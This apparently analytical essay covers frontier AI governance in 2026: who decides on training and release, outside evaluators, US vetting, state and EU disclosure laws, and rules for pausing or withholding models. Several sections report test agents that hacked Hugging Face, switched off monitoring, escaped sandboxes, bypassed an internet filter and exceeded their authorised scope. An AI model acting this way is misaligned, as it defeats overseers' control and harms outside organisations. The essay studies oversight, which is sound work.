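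Organisations don't always direct scrutiny to the people who need it most. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, found that most pull requests written jointly by people and AI closed without explicit review. Contributors with little responsibility for the code got approval faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members. These contributors may have submitted simpler changes, but they were also the least likely to know what a change could break.

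Pressure to use AI is more likely to increase its use than to make that use safe. A strong implementation climate encourages employees to use a tool, whereas safety climate is how far they think their organisation values safe work when it conflicts with speed. An insurer could strengthen both by rewarding handlers who find Heron's mistakes. If it rewards them only for using Heron and closing files, many may use it but check its work carelessly.

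The survey by Newman and colleagues provides some evidence of this conflict, although it did not measure safety climate directly. Of the developers who answered, 41 per cent felt pressure at least half the time to review faster. Since AI-assisted coding began, 42 per cent had felt it more often and 13 per cent less often. Interviewees blamed impatient colleagues, managers' beliefs about what AI can do, and targets for the number of merged changes. One said of code authors, "they want an approval, they don't want a review". These answers link pressure to shallower review, but not to more failures.

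He and colleagues can't separate the effect of their company's target from the effect of the extra volume, because they had no similar company without a target to compare it with. The target prompted many developers to start using AI, but output changed little on the date the target was announced and grew mainly as each developer used the tools. They recommend that companies set targets for the coverage and depth of review alongside those for output, and decide in advance which changes may skip human review.

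Requiring more review after a failure can overload the same reviewers. After outages on Amazon's retail website in March 2026, The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* reported that junior and mid-level engineers now needed a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon told Fortune (2026) that it had no such requirement, that only one of the incidents was related to AI, and that none involved AI-written code. Such a rule would send all the extra work to senior engineers, who are a company's scarcest reviewers. Unless the company also relieved them of other tasks, they would have to let the queue grow or approve changes they had barely read.

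## Who decides that a model may move to the next stage

A developer's managers nearly always decide whether a model may move to its next stage. Like an overloaded engineer who might approve a change to a program after barely reading it, they have limited time and information. They also have a financial interest in going ahead. Boards, outside evaluators, governments and regulators can influence the decision, but they mostly see what the developer shows them.

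| Possible gatekeeper | What it can see | What it can stop | Whom it answers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's managers | Everything the company records | Training, internal use and release | The board and investors |
| The developer's board | What managers report, and what else it asks for | All of these, if it will overrule the managers | Shareholders, a foundation or trustees, depending on the company |
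| Outside evaluators | Whatever their agreement with the developer covers | Nothing directly, but they can publish criticism | Their own boards and funders, and in part the developer that grants access |
| A national government | What developers hand over, and its own tests | A release, or use by particular customers | Voters and courts |
| Regulators under current AI laws | Mainly reports that the developer writes | Little before release | Legislatures and courts |

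### OpenAI's thresholds and the people who apply them

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* contains the company's rules for severe risks. The published version dates from April 2025, and by August 2026 OpenAI was preparing a new one, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI rates a model High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical if it could open up new ones. Under the framework, the company may not release a High model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A Critical model needs safeguards during development too, even if the company never plans to release it.

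At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from several departments, reviews whether the safeguards are good enough. According to OpenAI's announcement of these rules, the group can recommend approval, further testing or stronger protections. The company's leadership, which is responsible for the business but knows less about the risk than the group does, then accepts or rejects the recommendation. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions.

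OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, describes how the company weighs the evidence. OpenAI starts with tests whose warning levels it set in advance. These tests can help rule out a dangerous ability, but a score above the warning level doesn't prove that the model has it. OpenAI then considers attacks by expert testers, outside assessments and the quality of the tests before making an overall judgement. It has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule that out. It announced that Astra might be Critical for cybersecurity, then gathered more evidence and confirmed the rating on 1 September.

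A fixed pass mark would be easier for outsiders to check, but judgement allows for the uncertainty of the tests. Judgement also lets managers under commercial pressure explain away an inconvenient result, and an outsider would struggle to tell when they had done so. OpenAI reduces this problem by documenting why it accepts the remaining risk and what could make that reasoning fail. It could also list the results that would stop a release before testing begins, which it never did for GPT-2, and give that list to the board.

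The rules are vaguest about the move from research to internal use. The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models that OpenAI has released, but internal ones only "in some cases". In its November post, OpenAI requires a safety review before every new stage, but says only that the Safety Advisory Group and the board committee "may" be involved. OpenAI could apparently start using a model internally without either body considering it.

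### Anthropic's written arguments

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, relies more on written arguments than on fixed tests. It lists abilities that call for stronger protection and describes what a developer should be able to argue about each. For example, a model could plausibly sabotage a company's work if staff rely on it heavily and give it access to sensitive systems. Its developer should make a strong case that it won't do so in a way that substantially raises the odds of a global catastrophe. The case could draw on monitoring, code review and tests of whether the model can do damage unnoticed. Anthropic publishes its own reasoning in Risk Reports, with some redactions.

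These standards are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to meet them alone. It argues that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. The February 2026 rewrite that introduced this approach also dropped the company's pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic has kept some commitments that apply only when it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

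Anthropic's policy leaves room for judgement in its threshold for automated research. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible reason. The speed must be double both the expected rate and the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. That is just short of a doubling, and METR may have used a different baseline. Anthropic decides whether it has crossed the threshold, though reasonable people could disagree about the answer.

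Anthropic's managers can be checked by its board and by the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, both must approve a decision to proceed if it rests partly on marginal risk, meaning how much danger a model adds to what already exists. Since April, the trust has also been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers, according to the list of changes in Anthropic (2026). This gives the trustees a source of information besides the managers they are supposed to check.

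Google DeepMind also judges its own models under its Frontier Safety Framework. Under the September 2025 version, the company uses tests to detect when a model is approaching one of several Critical Capability Levels. If the model reaches a level, Google DeepMind reviews a safety case, a structured argument that the risks are acceptable, before releasing the model. That version extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

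Competitors can also influence a developer's decision. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. This is reasonable for a single release, because withholding a model achieves little once people can get the same ability elsewhere. But suppose three developers follow this rule and each has a model it considers too dangerous to release. If one of them misjudges its model and releases it, the other two may follow, so the least careful company in effect decides for all three. Requiring approval from a board and a trust doesn't solve this, but it means more people have to accept the reasoning.

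### Six days on site, then four months

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says such work is meant to confirm the company's safety claims and protect it against blind spots. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Such testing also doesn't show whether a company monitors all internal use of its models or how staff respond to a warning. Apollo benefits from demand for deeper evaluations, but the incident supports its argument, since one of the two models involved had not been released.

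Two METR researchers and one from another non-profit investigated that incident. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave them two days on site, then invited them back for a total of six. METR's August report counted more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. If all three investigators had spent eight hours a day on site just reading, they would have had about seven seconds for each. They delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered much less reliable than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that these agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. An investigation like this can establish that something happened without ruling out that something worse did too.

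The arrangement that OpenAI announced on 16 November allows much more time. Apollo's team of six will have roughly 500 working days over four months, compared with at most 18 on site for the earlier investigators. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what the other three assessors will do:

- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards, and will assess the company's monitoring.
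- Transluce will look for gaps in the tests OpenAI uses to check a model's alignment after training.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

thezvi thinks Goodfire's role resembles contract work. That may be useful to OpenAI, but a company that helps to improve a model is poorly placed to judge whether it should be released.

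Critics compare these terms with the "employee-like access" that Altman promised in September. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objects that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, reports that in many cases OpenAI approves the individual members of the assessors' teams. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's work would be narrower than METR had proposed. Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for two of the investigators of the Hugging Face incident before the company fired him and two other safety employees. He called Altman's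 promise "an awkward overpromise" and said OpenAI now wants to abandon it quietly.

OpenAI replies that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It says assessors can ask to speak to other employees and can request official statements about what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, also says the assessors have access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

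The reply is persuasive about some of the limits. A developer has good reason to protect its training methods, and assessors can test whether a monitor works without seeing every Slack message. Control over interviews is harder to defend. Even if no one intends to hide anything, OpenAI can easily leave out the employees an assessor most needs to meet if it picks the interviewees, such as the two who warned about poor monitoring before the Hugging Face incident.

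Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes one safeguard against this, which is Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. If OpenAI declines to confirm something Apollo learnt from an employee, Apollo can report the refusal and how it limits Apollo's conclusions, so readers can see where evidence is missing. But Apollo cannot delay a model, even if it finds a serious fault in the first week.

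### Approval for about twenty customers

Unlike the evaluators, the US government has shown that it can keep a model from the public. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order creating a framework for vetting the most advanced AI systems for national security risks. Officials may take up to 30 days to vet a system before its public release. ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) reports that the order described participation as voluntary and that officials had not fully developed the framework by 26 June.

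On that day, OpenAI announced that it was restricting GPT-5.6 Sol at the administration's request. At first, only about 20 customers could use the model. The administration had approved them, and OpenAI did not name them. OpenAI considered the model better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out attacks, and below its own risk threshold. But it acknowledged that the model could pose unforeseen risks, especially in combination with other tools, and gave that as a reason for a phased release. It objected to having the administration decide who got access first, saying that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", and it expected broader availability within weeks.

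Earlier that month, just after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to the public, Trump issued a directive blocking foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic complied by taking both models offline for everyone, probably because a public service can't easily establish every user's nationality. Officials had been worried about cyberattacks since Anthropic's warnings about Mythos Preview, although the company had presented Fable as a safer version of Mythos.

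By 26 June, Fable had been unavailable for two weeks. Anthropic was expanding access to Mythos 5 by August, so that model's shutdown lasted less than three months.

Many cybersecurity experts criticised the directive. Alex Stamos of Stanford University, who is also an executive at an AI security company, reviewed an analysis of research on Fable by Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud provider. He found no risks beyond those that other public models, including Chinese ones, already posed. If he is right, the shutdown deprived defenders of a useful tool without hindering attackers much. The government might have had classified evidence to the contrary, but then an independent person with a security clearance should have been able to check it.

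Political favour may also have played a part in these cases. OpenAI's chief executive discussed the release of GPT-5.6 Sol with the Commerce Secretary two days before the announcement. Anthropic took part in similar talks, but its relationship with the administration was worse, and the Pentagon had designated it a national security risk after it raised concerns about the use of AI in war. Two cases are not enough to establish that politics decided the outcome, and there were other differences between them. OpenAI had not yet released its model, whereas Anthropic's models were already in use, and the models may not have been equally dangerous. But without published criteria, the government can't show that it treated both companies by the same standard.

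### What companies must report

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act rules for general-purpose models all regulate mainly through disclosure. Kwon and Casper compared these laws in January 2026. The European entry in the table includes the Code of Practice, which explains how companies that sign it can meet the Act's requirements.

| Law | Before release | For internal use | After a serious incident |
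|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and a transparency report | Assess catastrophic risk, review it before "extensive" use and send the state confidential quarterly summaries | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| RAISE Act | As in California, and register with the state | As in California | Report within 72 hours, or 24 hours in case of imminent danger |
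| EU AI Act and Code | Assess and reduce systemic risk, and give regulators a detailed Model Report | Probably covers models that a company builds into its own working systems, with less detailed reporting | Report serious incidents at any stage of the model's life |

New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but developers have had to register since November, according to WXXI News. The European Union postponed its requirements for high-risk AI systems in July 2026, The National Law Review reported, but its rules for general-purpose models are separate.

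All three laws leave the decision to release a model with its developer. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission can ask a company to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model that is already on the market. A US federal bill from September 2025 would go further and ban the release of any model whose developer had not taken part in a government evaluation programme.

Most of the gaps Kwon and Casper found concern internal use. One is that the laws leave its boundaries unclear. Both state laws require a review before a company uses a model extensively in-house, but neither defines "extensively". Heron's developer could treat the model's use by 300 engineers as research because the model is still changing, or as practical work because the engineers depend on it every day. In Europe, the boundaries depend on how courts read several provisions together, including one that covers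 systems a company puts into service for its own use.

A developer can also change an internal model little by little without triggering a new assessment. Suppose Heron's developer promises to reassess the model whenever an update raises its score on a test of autonomous hacking by at least 5 per cent. Thirty updates of 1 per cent each would raise the score by 35 per cent, yet none would trigger a reassessment. The developer could avoid this by comparing each version with the last one it assessed rather than with the previous version. Under the state laws and the Code, however, the company largely decides which changes count, and the quarterly summaries show regulators the model's state only at intervals.

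Regulators also depend on the company for their information. The states receive summaries without the test results, and neither law gives them an independent way to verify what a company reports. For a model that never leaves the company, European regulators mainly see a general description of the company's procedures. The federal bill would let officials demand code, training data and weights, but they would first need to know that a model worth examining existed. New York's register helps officials find developers, but not the models those developers use internally. California protects employees who report dangers, which could give regulators some of the missing information, but the New York law has no such protection.

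Courts can act even if a company has followed its reporting duties, but only after something has gone wrong. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law, and calls the attack one of 80 known incidents. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from them. OpenAI replies that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards, and that every major AI laboratory faces the same challenge.

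Much of the state's evidence comes from the company's own disclosures. Bonta cites OpenAI's report in early October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. Voluntary disclosure is a weak basis for oversight because a developer that expects its disclosures to help a prosecutor may disclose less next time, unless the law requires it.

### Should an outsider be able to say no?

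The main argument for giving an outsider a veto is that the developer earns the revenue from a release while other people bear much of the risk. A hospital attacked by hackers using the model may never have bought anything from the company. Even honest internal reviewers can feel pressure to meet a launch date.

An outside veto would also improve the evidence developers provide. At present, a developer needs to convince only itself, and outsiders can't verify most of what it publishes. If it needed someone else's consent, it would have to supply data that a sceptic could check. Anthropic writes that it would probably be best for third parties to decide whether developers' safety arguments are adequate. The company might benefit if this rule also slowed its competitors, but it would give up some of its power.

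One practical objection is that too few people can do the work. An assessment like Apollo's takes six people four months, so a team can complete three a year. If five developers each produced a new frontier model every two months, an agency would need ten such teams, or 60 specialists, to assess all 30 models a year, and the developers want to hire the same specialists. Each assessment would finish two months after the next model had arrived. It would be better for a reviewer to stay inside a company, examine its methods continuously, and do a short additional check of each model. Anthropic's policy allows something similar, since one analysis can cover a broad category of models.

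Delay can also reduce safety. In the earlier example of a four-month head start, a review that kept the cyber model from defenders for 30 days without slowing the attackers would raise the share of systems still exposed from 25 to 50 per cent. But a review doesn't have to delay release by its full length. Anthropic's staff had used Mythos Preview for six weeks before selected partners received it, so a 30-day review could have taken place during that time.

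Political favour is the most serious objection to a government veto, because money can improve expertise and speed but won't remove a government's temptation to reward its friends. The Fable case suggests some limits on a veto. The government would have to publish its criteria in advance, name the dangerous ability, decide by a deadline and give reasons that a court could review. It would also have to explain why similar models could stay on the market, the question Stamos raised. Some evidence would have to stay secret, but a judge could examine it.

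Separating the investigation from the decision would help too. Independent evaluators could establish what a model can do, and the government would be allowed to block it only on the basis of their findings. Officials would then need evidence to block a model from a company they disliked, and evaluators would not have to make a political decision. This would work only if the developer neither chooses the evaluators nor decides whom they may interview. The White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that OpenAI and five other companies signed in September, calls for independent assessments but does not create a veto.

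A veto that applied only to public release would have come too late to prevent the Hugging Face attack, which took place during testing, or most of the damage Mythos Preview did inside Anthropic. To prevent such incidents, an outsider would need a say before staff connect a new model to the company's systems. At that point the public has not heard of the model, and usually only the developer's employees have tested it.

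## Pausing, withholding and withdrawing a model

Anyone with a say at that early point needs to know what would justify a refusal. A stopping rule specifies in advance what evidence would halt an activity, which activity would halt, and what must happen before it resumes. A developer pauses a model by interrupting its training, testing or internal use. It withholds a model by not releasing it as planned, and withdraws one by removing a version people already use, as OpenAI did with an update that made GPT-4o overly flattering.

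### What a stopping rule has to settle

Suppose Heron's developer worries that the model will try to leave its sandbox. The developer might stop all training in which Heron uses tools after two attempts in any 10,000 tasks, and resume it once a repaired version has completed 30,000 similar tasks without an attempt. By the rule of three, that would put the rate of attempts below about one in 10,000, half the rate that triggered the stop. Under this rule, managers can't argue afterwards about whether two attempts were serious enough to justify stopping, and an outsider with access to the logs can check both the stop and the restart.

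Real rules are seldom this complete. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that have published such policies, which typically set thresholds for dangerous abilities. A threshold defines what evidence should trigger a response, but a company also has to decide whether crossing it stops training or only release, and how much protection would be enough to continue. Sometimes even the evidence is left unspecified. The government order that led Anthropic to take Claude Fable 5 offline in June cited "undefined national security concerns", according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*.

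The table applies the three questions to seven decisions by OpenAI and Anthropic between August and November 2026.

| Decision | Evidence | What stopped | What restarts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August: Astra | OpenAI could not rule out Critical cyber abilities | Internal work on Astra that did not meet stronger controls | Meeting those controls |
| OpenAI, August: training | Agents under test had broken into Hugging Face | Reinforcement learning aimed at deployment, for two weeks, and the largest planned run | OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August, after strengthening its safeguards |
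| OpenAI, September | An agent in training reached the internet | Training, testing and tool use for the most capable models | OpenAI's confidence in new safeguards; it resumed on 1 October |
| OpenAI, September: GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | Public release, planned for October | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead on 17 November |
| Anthropic: release | Filters against misuse were too weak for more capable models | General release of new frontier models | Better filters, with no date |
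| Anthropic: internal use | Testing, monitoring and controls were unfinished | Full internal deployment of one frontier model | More testing and stronger monitoring |
| Anthropic: pretraining | No incident; Anthropic had raised its own standard | Pretraining of the next model | January at the earliest, if Anthropic is satisfied with its progress |

### Two weeks in August, eleven days in September

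OpenAI's August decisions followed the attack on Hugging Face by agents it was testing in July. Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) that the company had paused internal work on Astra that fell short of its new controls, while work that met them could continue. The two-week training pause, which OpenAI announced on 18 August, was broader, but it was defined by its length rather than by a test. Whether two weeks was long enough depended on what the company repaired in that time. About three weeks after the largest training run restarted, another agent escaped.

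On 20 September an agent in a training run bypassed a filter on internet addresses and queried an outside chatbot, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run, then nearly all other activity by its most capable models. Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI's later account supports Press Trust of India's explanation, though the earlier incidents may well have made the company quicker to act.

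OpenAI set a vague condition for restarting, that it be confident in its additional safeguards. It cut frontier training off from the internet and had teams of its own agents try to escape their sandboxes. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's findings that the agents discovered previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how OpenAI had set up its own services. These let the agents leave their sandboxes, move between systems, reach the live internet and communicate with agents they were supposed to be isolated from. OpenAI fixed the faults and resumed training on 1 October.

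One of the flaws was in Brotli, a data compression tool that many web services use. Its maintainers had fixed the underlying fault in February without knowing it was a security problem, but did not release a new version at the time. The pause therefore led to a fix for other Brotli users too.

It is less clear that OpenAI's own systems were ready. In the statement quoted by The Tribune, the company said it had found no easy way for agents to get online undetected by its monitors. Agents might still have managed it by a harder route, or by one that the monitors recorded but nobody acted on in time. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, published weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions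 from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had since patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. OpenAI therefore based its decision to restart mainly on its own tests, which it described publicly on 23 October, three weeks after training had resumed.

### Harm during training

A release schedule begins with a finished model, but the September escape happened while OpenAI was still training one. In reinforcement learning on agent tasks, many copies of a model may take actions in real software. If the sandbox has a hole, those actions can affect the outside world just as a released model's can. A model in training may also behave less well, since models in development may not yet have completed their safety and alignment training, as OpenAI points out in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. By late October, OpenAI had informed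 more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

Developers' safety policies were slow to reflect this. In September Altman wrote that the industry's older frameworks had focused on deploying finished models and that the focus now had to shift to development. The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports that OpenAI now writes a safety case before any reinforcement learning run that it expects to substantially improve a frontier model's abilities. The safety case would have to cover the training environment as well as the model, because the agent got out through a misconfigured service in September.

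Stopping a model's training is less disruptive than withdrawing the model after release, because no customers depend on it yet. The developer loses time and the use of expensive chips. However, developers save copies of a model during training, so they can resume from the last one.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and its replacement

OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra became public on 28 September, while training was still paused. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) attributes the decision to internal tests in which the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do. Vetting customers would not have solved this problem. OpenAI held back only the strongest version and did sell a cheaper model of the same generation, GPT-6.1 Sol.

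GPT-6.2 Astra came out fifty days later, on 17 November, for ChatGPT subscribers and through the API on the same day. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) reports that it scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra, the September model, on a test of long professional tasks, at less than a third of the cost per task. OpenAI also cut its prices for input and output by 20 per cent. By the launch, OpenAI had changed how it trained models, with offline environments, repaired sandboxes and stronger monitoring. Its agreements with four outside assessors were only a day old, too recent to have influenced the launch much.

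None of these changes is evidence about the fault that kept GPT-6.1 Astra off the market. Better containment protects the public from a model in training, but a customer's agent works on the customer's systems, outside OpenAI's sandbox. The relevant evidence would be both models' results on the same scope tests. OpenAI gave such figures for its specialised cyber models. Without this comparison, customers can't tell whether a developer has repaired a fault or lowered its standard.

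OpenAI also had a commercial reason to release a new model. After the September release, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 beat GPT-6 Astra on some coding tests, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon overtook it on a general index run by the evaluation company Artificial Analysis. OpenAI may have released the new model only because it had fixed the fault, but it had more to gain from judging the repair sufficient than it had two months earlier.

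### What Anthropic has on hold

On 30 November, Amodei announced several delays at Anthropic. The company delayed the pretraining of its next model by six weeks, from November to January, and may postpone it again if its progress on safety and security is unsatisfactory by then. News reports conflated the delays. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, described a six-week delay to a public release. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that the company had pushed back training.

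The hold on release is separate and has no fixed length. In the passage Johnson quotes, Amodei writes that Anthropic "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until it can improve its misuse classifiers, the filters that recognise dangerous requests. The classifiers did not yet meet the standard he thinks more capable models require. The company also delayed full internal deployment of one frontier model, which he does not name, and limited its use while testing continued.

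The hold covers new models, so it does not withdraw Fable 5.2, which had come out about three weeks earlier. That launch is consistent with a "recent" pause if Anthropic decided on the hold afterwards, or if the hold applies only to models more capable than Fable 5.2. Amodei's remark about the standard for "more capable models" fits the second explanation better, though both could be true. Either way, the insurer in the earlier examples could keep using Fable 5.2. It would notice the release hold as soon as it expected an upgrade, but it would notice the pretraining delay much later, because a model that starts pretraining in January still needs months of further training and testing.

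Anthropic is using the six-week delay to make its models harder to steal and to improve their alignment. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and is replacing outside software with its own. It has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It is also moving more than 100 employees, including senior technical leaders, to safety and security work, in addition to dozens who had already moved. Those people would otherwise have been building models, so the transfers may slow the company for longer than the delay.

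### The argument that competition prevents stopping

Many people doubt that developers will stop when they should, because stopping is expensive, competitors gain from it, most of the harm it prevents would fall on others, and nobody can enforce a company's promise to itself. If all of this is true, a developer will stop when it can afford to, which may not be when the danger is greatest.

**Pausing puts a developer at a competitive disadvantage**, according to both OpenAI and Anthropic. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave the disadvantage from its September pause as a reason for common standards. Amodei calls Anthropic's delays "costly". *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes him as saying that leading US companies are "rarely more than a few months apart".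 If a company is three months ahead, a six-week delay uses up about half its lead.

*I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October Amodei defended Anthropic's record partly by pointing out that it had held Mythos back for four months. The length of the delay depends on where one starts counting. Staff had an early version in late February and the public got a model of the same class in June, but some of that time would have gone into ordinary testing anyway. Even so, Anthropic could have sold Mythos Preview widely in April and chose not to.

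Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 per cent when the market opened after the November delay was announced. The company had been listed for eleven days and was worth roughly $1.3 trillion, so the gain was around $90 billion. The rise is weak evidence that investors reward caution, because some may have taken the delay as a sign of an unusually powerful model. Rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption, which the company has not confirmed. An opening price is also a poor guide to whether shareholders would tolerate a delay that reduced sales, which the pretraining delay could not do for months.

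**Competitors may carry on and gain from the delay**, and a developer usually cannot tell whether they do. The Greek technology site InfoCom reports that OpenAI presented its September pause as a decision it had to make without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards.

Amodei replies that good practice spreads, an effect he calls the race to the top. In his November essay, he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. After a few such messages, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. OpenAI's promise in the autumn to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators gives this some support. But accepting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than losing weeks of training. Amodei also acknowledges that the method works best for the leading company,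 and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

**Most of the harm would fall on others.** Suppose Heron's developer could remove a 1 per cent chance of a $500 billion accident by stopping for six weeks. The expected saving is $5 billion. If the developer would pay for only a tenth of the damage, through lawsuits and lost trust, its own expected saving is $500 million. If stopping alone would also send $2 billion of its profits to a competitor, it would lose $1.5 billion on balance, even though stopping is best for everyone as a whole. The developer would gain from stopping if its competitors stopped too, because it would lose hardly any profits to them. It would also gain if courts made it pay for half the damage, because its own expected saving would rise to $2.5 billion. Whether it gains from stopping therefore depends on the law as well as on competition.

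**A company can drop its promise.** In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic thus adopted the competition argument itself. The change is good evidence that a company can abandon a voluntary pledge just when close competition makes it hard to keep.

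The delays since then do not contradict the new policy. Anthropic was ahead when it announced its November delay. In mid-November, Fable 5.2 scored 65 on Artificial Analysis's index, against 62 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 60 for Gemini 4 Carbon. The delay therefore does not show what Anthropic would do if it were in second place.

OpenAI's September pause is stronger evidence against the argument, because the company stopped nearly all work with its best models during a close race, with no law requiring it to. But agents had already escaped twice in about ten weeks. By then, continuing was risky too, since a third escape could have led to lawsuits, new laws or a serious attack. The pauses of 2026 suggest that a developer can stop despite competition after a visible failure or while it leads. They give much less reason to expect a developer to stop when the danger is only a forecast and a competitor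 is ahead.

### Doubts about the six-week delay

Outsiders can't readily check that the delay is real. The November start date was an internal plan, so nobody outside Anthropic could see that it passed without a training run. Even if the run starts in January, a sceptic could say that the company was never going to be ready sooner. Anthropic could ask the evaluators now working inside the company to confirm the delay, which could settle most of these doubts. Pretraining occupies tens of thousands of chips for weeks, so it would be hard to hide from someone who can read the computing clusters' records. Planning documents from before the announcement would show whether November had been a serious target. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes embedded evaluators as the key step for verifying any commitment to slow down.

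Others accept that the delay is real but think it is far too short. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, used a model of AI progress to estimate that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues, so the later run can start with better methods. Lifland thinks his model slightly underestimates the delay. By his model, the company's 14-day wait before a new AI model helps with research would achieve more, delaying the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout. He thinks the risk can become very small only after many years of slower progress. Since the United States is nowhere near that far ahead of China, he favours pausing AI research as soon as possible while seeking an international agreement.

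Lifland's estimate depends on many uncertain assumptions, and it measures how long the delay postpones dangerous models, not how much safer it makes them. Six weeks may be enough to move a training run to a cluster that is harder to break into. But the delay looks small by Amodei's own standard. In September he wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk, and six weeks is 6 to 12 per cent of that.

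A third criticism is that slowing down helps the companies already in front. A halt that applied to everyone would preserve the existing order, with Anthropic at the top, and a large company can spare 100 engineers for security work more easily than a small one can. Le Pogam's complaint that established firms would write the rules reflects the same concern. The criticism is weak against Anthropic's own delay, which gives competitors six weeks to catch up, but stronger against the laws Amodei proposes. Lawmakers could reduce the problem by applying the rules only to models near the frontier, so that newcomers wouldn't bear the full burden of the rules until their models were as dangerous as the leaders'.

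### A stopping rule for every developer

If competition is the obstacle, the natural remedy is a rule that stops every developer at the same point. OpenAI had said in September that it would advocate international approaches to deciding "when and how development should slow or stop". On 30 November, hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on a series of capability thresholds and demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that the first threshold would focus on monitorability, because OpenAI finds that more capable models are harder to monitor.

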